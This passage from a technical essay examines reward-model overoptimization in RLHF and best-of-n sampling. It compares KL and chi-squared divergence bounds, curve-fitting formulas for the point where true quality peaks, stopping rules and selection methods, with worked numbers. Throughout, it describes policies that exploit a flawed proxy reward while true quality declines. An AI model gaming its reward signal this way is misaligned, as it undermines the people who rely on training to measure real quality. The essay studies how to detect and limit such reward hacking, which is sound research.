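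If true reward has light tails, it hardly changes, because the policy has hardly moved. Another policy at the same KL divergence might write better answers. Gold reward would then not be a function of d, so there would be no single curve to fit.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* also argues informally that a run held at a fixed KL budget may end with quality no better than at the start. After reaching the KL limit, the policy can still raise its proxy reward by making the overrated answers more extreme. To stay within the budget, it has to produce them less often or let its other answers get worse. When proxy reward is already very high, letting the other answers get worse reduces it less.

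Current reward models don't seem to be this bad. An open 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. A search for adversarial texts also found none that would raise reward much for little KL. A policy that wrote the best of these texts 1% of the time would use 13 nats of KL to gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

Light-tailed errors alone don't make a KL budget safe, though. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that if errors are light-tailed and also independent of quality, true reward keeps rising without a peak as the penalty weight approaches zero, at least where true reward has no upper limit. Gao and colleagues did find peaks, so the paper suggests that errors and quality are related, and that the answers a reward model overrates most also tend to be bad. I think this is the more pressing problem in practice, but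 KL divergence doesn't measure how strong that relationship is.

### Chi-squared divergence

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes using the chi-squared divergence, which is much more sensitive to rare answers than KL divergence is. It is the average of p/p₀ over the policy's answers, minus 1, whereas KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio. In the example with t = 1,000, the overrated answers became ten million times as likely, which contributes 0.16 nats to the KL divergence but 100,000 to the chi-squared divergence.

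Their theorem needs only the correlation ρ between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's answers. With both gains in standard deviations of those answers' scores,

true gain ≥ (1/ρ) × (proxy gain − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared divergence))

For best-of-n, this guarantee gives a stopping point before anyone has measured a curve. The chi-squared divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. If proxy reward is normally distributed, the guaranteed gain peaks at 0.71 standard deviations at n of about 10 when ρ = 0.9, and at 0.31 at n = 4 when ρ = 0.7. These numbers are very cautious because the guarantee has to cover the worst case. If proxy and true reward were jointly normal, the true gain with ρ = 0.9 would be about 1.4 at n = 10 and would keep rising with n.

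The guarantee doesn't help for PPO at the usual distances. The chi-squared divergence is at least exp(KL) − 1, which is more than 10²³ at 55 nats. A divergence that large can't be estimated by sampling, because it depends on answers too rare to appear in the sample.

Laidlaw and colleagues use the chi-squared divergence as a training penalty, not as an axis. In their RLHF experiment, they tried many strengths of each penalty and kept the best:

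| Penalty | Median gold reward | Standard deviation over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 16.94 | 0.07 |
| KL | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| None | 9.16 | 0.80 |

The reference policy scored 16.37. Both penalties prevented the collapse, and the gap between them is smaller than the variation among the KL runs, so the theorem is a stronger reason to switch than this experiment.

### Two formulas that agree early

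A good axis still leaves the choice of formula. Take the earlier PPO example, with α = 1 and β = 1/3, and fit a quadratic in d that passes through the same points at d = 1 and d = 3:

| d | KL (nats) | PPO formula | Quadratic in d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.32 | 1.34 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 2.46 | −1.27 |

The curves differ by at most about 6% between the two matched points, but the quadratic peaks at about 10 nats and the PPO formula at 55. Replotting the run in steps wouldn't remove this disagreement, because it would move both curves sideways together.

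Stopping too late would be a worse mistake here than stopping too early. If the PPO formula is right and the developer stops at 10 nats, the run loses 20% of the attainable gain. If the quadratic is right and the developer continues to 55 nats, the policy ends up well below the reference policy. Without evidence to separate the formulas, it is safer to assume the earlier peak.

More measurements could in principle distinguish the two formulas. If one were exactly right and gold scores had a standard deviation of 1, about 900 scored answers at each of d = 1, 2 and 3 would put the curves two standard errors apart. But both formulas are empirical, and a real curve could easily differ from either by a few percent. Even with data on both sides of the peak, the two formulas fitted DPO win rates about equally well.

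### Compute, and curves that level off

Extrapolation has worked much better in reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, where a program compares the answer to a math problem with the known solution. The proxy is then very close to the goal, and performance usually rises and levels off. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the pass rate R on held-out problems as a function of compute C:

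R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the level the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain is reached, and B sets the steepness. The curve is a sigmoid when compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis.

"The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs" fits a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8-billion-parameter model's training run, using its ScaleRL recipe. When the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours, the new measurements closely followed the extrapolated curve. The paper also repeats a smaller run three times to see how much the fit varies, and uses an error margin of ±0.02 for A, the performance level at which the curve flattens out.

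This is impressive, but the second half of the run was relatively easy to predict. By the paper's own coefficients (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000.

The choice of formula also affected the extrapolation. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same data, it predicted that the pass rate would approach 1.0, but the rate leveled off near 0.65. Leaving out more of the early measurements lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645.

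The sigmoid doesn't always extrapolate best. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a straight line in the logarithm of compute. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in two runs, one on math problems and one on math and coding problems. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 steps, where the curves were often nearly indistinguishable, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The math run stayed closer to the straight line, but the mixed run leveled off, and the sigmoid predicted its average score better. With both formulas, forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for math.

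Developers face the same ambiguity between formulas here, but it matters less. A pass rate can't exceed 1, which limits how wrong a forecast can be once the curve is high. If the curve only levels off, training for too long wastes compute but doesn't make the model worse, so developers don't need to know exactly where the plateau begins.

A peak is harder to forecast than a plateau because the slope has to change sign. Data from the rising part of the curve show how quickly the gains are shrinking, which may be enough to estimate a plateau. They contain much less information about how badly the reward model will fail on answers the policy doesn't write yet, and those failures probably turn the curve down.

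Performance can decline even with checkable rewards. In one of the older recipes that Khatri and colleagues tested, training became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as more and more answers were cut off at the length limit. A sigmoid fitted to the run before that point could only have predicted further improvement, because the curve cannot decrease.

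## Measuring the peak instead of extrapolating to it

A developer who can score some answers for true quality can measure the peak instead of forecasting it. With best-of-n, they can score a pool of answers and calculate the best n from it. With PPO or DPO, they can score checkpoints during training and keep the best one. One stopping rule needs no true scores during the run, but it requires a firm limit on how wrong the proxy can be.

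### How often a best-of-n curve can turn

Best-of-n depends only on how the proxy ranks the answers. Write Q(u) for the average true reward of answers at proxy percentile u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest-scoring answers to 1 for the highest. As in the derivation of the KL formula, the selected answer's percentile has density n·u^(n−1), so the expected true reward of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

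with the integral running from 0 to 1. The single curve Q therefore determines the result for every n.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state a theorem that V has at most one turning point for any bounded true reward. The theorem is too broad, so a developer who finds a peak cannot be sure that there is no better one further along. For example, suppose that true reward is 0 for answers below the median, 1 between the 50th and 99th percentiles, 0 between the 99th and 99.99th, and 1 above that. Expected true reward is then 0.93 for best-of-6, 0.06 for best-of-500 and 0.99 for best-of-50,000, so the curve turns twice.

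*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version that does hold, which is that V has no more turning points than Q. Going from n samples to n + 1 changes the expected true reward by the slope of Q integrated over all percentiles u, with weights u^n(1 − u). This weighting can smooth out turning points in Q but can't create new ones. The weights are largest at u = n/(n + 1), so whether a 25th sample helps depends mostly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 96th percentile.

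If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V can't have a second peak, so a developer can increase n until another sample stops helping, and no larger n will do better.

### Calculating the best n

HedgeTune, the method that Khalaf and colleagues propose, finds the n at which the slope of V is zero:

∫ Q(u) · (1 + n ln u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n ln u is negative below u = exp(−1/n) and positive above it, so increasing n moves probability from answers below that percentile to answers above it. At the best n, this shift brings no further gain. To find this n, the developer scores a set of answers with both the proxy and a gold model, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, solves the equation numerically and rounds n to a whole number.

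Take Q(u) = u − 0.25u^100. True reward rises with the proxy up to about the 97th percentile, then drops to 0.75 at the very top. The expected reward is

V(n) = n/(n + 1) − 0.25n/(n + 100)

and its slope is zero where n + 100 = 5(n + 1), which gives n = 23.75.

| n | Expected true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.907 |
| 24 | 0.912 |
| 131 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.77 |

Extrapolating would have done worse here. If a developer measured true reward without error at n = 1, 4 and 16, and fitted Gao and colleagues' quadratic to the gains, the fitted curve would peak at n = 131 with a reward of 0.95. The actual reward there is 0.85, so following the forecast would lose 15% of the attainable gain, while staying at n = 16 would lose only 1%. This Q is invented, and the quadratic may suit real reward models better, but the developer could not have detected the error from the measurements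 up to n = 16.

### True scores at the top of the ranking

In best-of-64, nearly half of the selected answers come from the top 1% of the ranking. A developer who scores a random sample of answers uses most of the gold labels on answers that best-of-64 will rarely select.

Gui and colleagues derive a limit on extrapolation from this. Suppose two reward models have the same Q up to the 99.9th percentile and differ above it. At n = 16, their expected true rewards can differ by at most 1.6% of the reward's range. At n = 1,000, they can differ by up to 63%. Measurements at small n therefore can't show whether a reward model fails at the top, and Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

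One of their simulations shows how late a decline can come. They added heavy-tailed noise to a bounded true reward, which in theory must eventually bring best-of-n back down to the quality of a random answer. The decline was clear by n = 512 with the heaviest tails, but the curve for the mildest tails was still rising at that point.

Khalaf and colleagues used Coste and colleagues' data, in which a gold reward model had scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts, or about 10 million answers in total. They trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with and without label noise. Some proxies produced the usual peak, and HedgeTune located it. Others made the answers worse from the first extra sample, so the best n was 1. In a few cases, true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n, which Khalaf and colleagues call reward grokking. A developer who stopped at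 the first decline would miss the later rise.

Gui and colleagues also checked whether a cap on n still helps on data not used to choose it. They used 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. On one part of the data, they tested whether the four answers with the highest proxy scores were worse than the prompt's average, and if so they chose a cap. They then measured the gain from the cap on the other part. Declines were rare and occurred only in code generation. The test reliably predicted where a cap would help, although ordinary ranking accuracy predicted it about as well. With 32 answers per prompt, the experiment couldn't detect declines that begin at a larger n.

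The researchers used larger pools for mathematics, with 256 answers per problem, and tested four reward models. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none showed a statistically supported decline in accuracy. When the researchers hid the question, accuracy on competition problems with one reward model peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6 percentage points by n = 256. The answers were the same in both cases, so changing only what the reward model reads can require a new calibration.

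### A guarantee that true reward won't fall

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues derive a stopping rule that prevents overoptimization if the developer can bound the proxy's error. They work with small environments that have a finite number of states and actions.

Their argument is geometric. A policy can be represented by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. This list is a point in a space with one dimension for each state-action pair, and the points for all possible policies fill a flat-sided solid. A reward function is a direction in the same space. The further a policy's point lies in that direction, the higher its expected reward.

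Optimization first moves the point straight in the proxy's direction. If the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees away, true reward rises too. Eventually the point reaches a side of the solid and can only slide along it. Proxy reward then rises more slowly, and true reward may fall.

Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and φ the angle between the proxy and the current direction of travel. In the worst case, the true reward's direction is θ + φ away from the direction of travel, and true reward falls if this sum exceeds 90 degrees. Proxy reward rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The rule is therefore to stop as soon as

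proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × maximum rate

With θ = 10°, the run can continue until proxy reward is rising at 17% of its maximum rate. With θ = 30° it has to stop at 50%, and with θ = 60° at 87%. (The paper's pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round, but its theorem and corollary are correct.)

The developer must know θ, or at least an upper bound on it. If the bound is too low, the guarantee no longer holds and the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or from expert judgments of true reward, so the rule may still need gold labels before the run.

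They tested the rule on grid worlds, random environments and decision trees with at most a few hundred states. Across 30,400 combinations of environment, reward and settings, true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3%. The rule prevented every decline, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the environment. The rule stops as soon as any one possible true reward within the angle θ would start to fall, even though most of the others would still be rising.

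Giving up that much for a guarantee may be worthwhile when any decline would be dangerous, but it is a lot to give up in ordinary post-training. Under the PPO formula, even a KL budget a quarter of the optimal size loses only 15% of the gain. The rule would also be hard to apply to a language model, where every partly written answer is a separate state. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the list of frequencies from sampled runs, but they expect this to be resource-intensive and noisy.

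### Stopping after the score has fallen

A simpler method is to evaluate the policy regularly and stop once its score has dropped. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds this into the scheduler of a platform where many customers share GPUs. When a job's evaluation score falls k times in a row (k = 2 for RLHF), the scheduler ends the job, frees the GPUs and keeps the best checkpoint.

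The test was entirely simulated. The researchers generated 200 jobs at a time, 80% of them RLHF, with invented score curves. In 60% of the RLHF jobs, the score peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through and then fell. In the other 40%, it kept rising apart from noise.

| Stopping rule | Overoptimizing runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Two falls in the evaluation score | 99% | 1.5% |
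| Fixed point, 65% of the way through | 100% | 64.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38% | 25% |

Despite these good detection rates, the share of GPU time that jobs spent after their peak fell only from 34.5% to 26.9%. The scheduler received a new RLHF score after every 15% of a run, so if the score peaks at 60%, the second fall shows up only at 90%, when just 10% of the run is left to save. With evaluations every 5%, the rule saved 24% of the planned compute, compared with 10% at the default 15% spacing and under 1% with evaluations every 30%.

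More frequent evaluation makes false alarms more likely, because neighboring scores differ less relative to the noise. When Zhang and colleagues raised the noise to a standard deviation of 0.12, the highest level they tested, the rule caught only 70% of the overoptimizing runs and stopped 14% of the healthy ones. The rule may do worse on real curves, because gold reward is nearly flat for a long stretch around its peak. If a score is perfectly flat apart from independent noise, two falls in a row occur after about eight evaluations on average. A developer with scores as noisy as those in the creative-writing experiments would need a larger k or more answers per evaluation. Zhang and colleagues say the main validation still missing is a test on recorded training runs.

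Even so, the rule doesn't require a formula or any assumption about the proxy. Training past the peak uses extra compute but doesn't make the final model worse, since the best checkpoint has been saved.

### Choosing a checkpoint afterwards

A developer can also finish the run and then choose a checkpoint. *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) does this on a task that scores rendered output partly by image similarity. The researchers evaluated the starting model and the checkpoints after 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 iterations on 150 development items. Checkpoint 100 was best on every comparison measure, and they selected it before running the final test on 945 other items.

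The separate test matters for estimating the height of the peak. A success rate near 50% on 150 items has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If six checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest-scoring one would score about 5 points above its true success rate on average. The developer would lose nothing by choosing that checkpoint, but without the separate test would report too high a score.

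*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) compares using validation scores and using KL budgets to choose a setting that controls how far a fixed policy may change in a simulated running task. Choosing by validation score found the best setting. The KL budgets usually led to a neighboring setting, with little loss in performance. The loosest budget also found the best setting, so the comparison provides little evidence about the danger of setting a budget too high.

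Evaluation becomes more important when developers drop the KL penalty. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), another academic experiment, uses GRPO with neither a penalty nor a reference model. Its reward is 1 if an agent leaves a room in time and 0 otherwise, so the policy optimizes the actual goal. With a learned reward, developers who dropped the reference model would also lose the ability to track a KL budget, because measuring KL divergence requires the reference policy's probabilities.

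Other training setups keep a weak KL penalty. VeRL, a widely used training library, uses a penalty weight of 0.001 by default, according to Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*. Their method tests settings on a small model and abandons a trial when, for several steps in a row, KL divergence grows too quickly or training reward falls. These checks are reasonable for their tasks, which have checkable answers. Against a learned reward model, training reward usually keeps rising past the peak, so the check for falling reward wouldn't catch overoptimization.

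A developer can also weaken the penalty over time. Ackermann and colleagues divided the penalty weight by the number of the current training stage. This worked better than a constant weight but worse than periodically resetting the reference policy.

### Selection rules that flatten the decline

Soft best-of-n makes the choice of n matter less. Like the exponential tilting in Aouad and colleagues' experiment, it picks one of n answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(s × proxy reward). At s = 0, every answer is equally likely. As s grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-n.

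HedgeTune can also choose s. At the best s, proxy and true reward are on average uncorrelated among the answers that soft best-of-n would pick from a given set, so favoring high proxy scores more strongly would not raise the true reward. In Khalaf and colleagues' experiments, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen s reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly flat as n grew. But choosing s requires the same gold scores as choosing n.

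In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) instead lower the scores of unfamiliar answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the policy. The network makes larger errors on unusual answers, and they use its error as a penalty on the proxy reward. Training this network requires no gold labels.

They tested the penalty on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with up to 512 samples. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512:

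| Task | Proxy reward | Proxy reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty shrank the decline on every task and raised the peak, but it didn't remove the decline. On the two harder tasks, the reward model was so unreliable that ignoring it worked best. Part of the benefit may come from formatting, because in the paper's main example the answer that the penalty demoted was wrong and also lacked the required format. On GSM8K, accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a penalty weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with 0.8, so a developer still needs some correct answers to tune the weight.

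Results for robots are weaker. In a paper on reward hacking in robot control, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a simulated robot sample up to 75 short action sequences and carry out the one that a verifier scored highest. They added errors to the verifier's predictions. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of its tasks safely.

| Verifier error | Best-of-75 | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|
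| Simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% |

Each figure comes from 600 episodes, so a gap of 4 points is only about 1.5 standard errors. The best s also differed for each error, and the researchers picked it on the same tasks that the table reports.

They also tried changing how heavily the verifier weighted safety relative to task progress. For each of the two errors in the arm's response, they fitted the weights to 6,750 true scores from three tasks (90 decisions with 75 candidates each). On the other 57 tasks, safe completion rose slightly for one error, from 52.3% to 53.9%, and fell for the other, from 54.2% to 48.8%. The scores from three tasks were evidently a poor substitute for scores from the other 57.

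### How many gold labels each approach needs

Calibration can require far fewer gold scores than the 10 million Khalaf and colleagues used. To measure best-of-n directly, a developer needs gold scores only for the answers the reward model picks. These are the first answer to each prompt, then the reward model's favorite among the first two, the first four, and so on. Each doubling changes the pick only half the time, so measuring up to n = 1,024 takes an average of 6 gold scores per prompt.

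| Approach | Labels per prompt | Labels for 800 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a curve to n = 1, 4 and 16 | 2.5 | 2,000 |
| Measure every doubling up to 128 | 4.5 | 3,600 |
| Measure every doubling up to 1,024 | 6 | 4,800 |
| Score a whole pool of 12,600 answers | 12,600 | 10.1 million |

Scoring only the winners gives a noisier curve than scoring the whole pool, but gold reward changes so little near the peak that a rough curve is enough. The larger drawback is that measuring up to n = 1,024 requires generating 819,200 answers, compared with 12,800 for the fit. Anyone who plans to use best-of-1,024 will generate that many for every 800 requests anyway.

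For PPO, forecasting the peak takes fewer measurements than finding it directly, but each must be more precise. In the earlier example, the curves that peak at 55 and 106 nats differ by 0.05 standard deviations of gold reward at 4 nats. Separating them by two standard errors takes about 1,900 scored answers at that point, even if the formula is exactly right and α is known. To find the peak directly, a developer only has to recognize checkpoints that are clearly worse. On the 55-nat curve, a policy at twice the peak's KL divergence scores 0.19 standard deviations lower than the policy at the peak. Scoring 200 answers per checkpoint separates the two by about two standard errors, so twenty checkpoints would take 4,000 answers in total.

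The labels would cost $1,200 at 30 cents each, the price implied by Dubois and colleagues' figures. People usually compare answers instead of scoring them, and a comparison carries less information, so the measurement would really need a few times as many labels. That is still far fewer than the earlier estimate of 200,000 comparisons for a precise curve. On these assumptions, the PPO forecast saves about half of the labels, plus the compute the run would have used beyond its peak.
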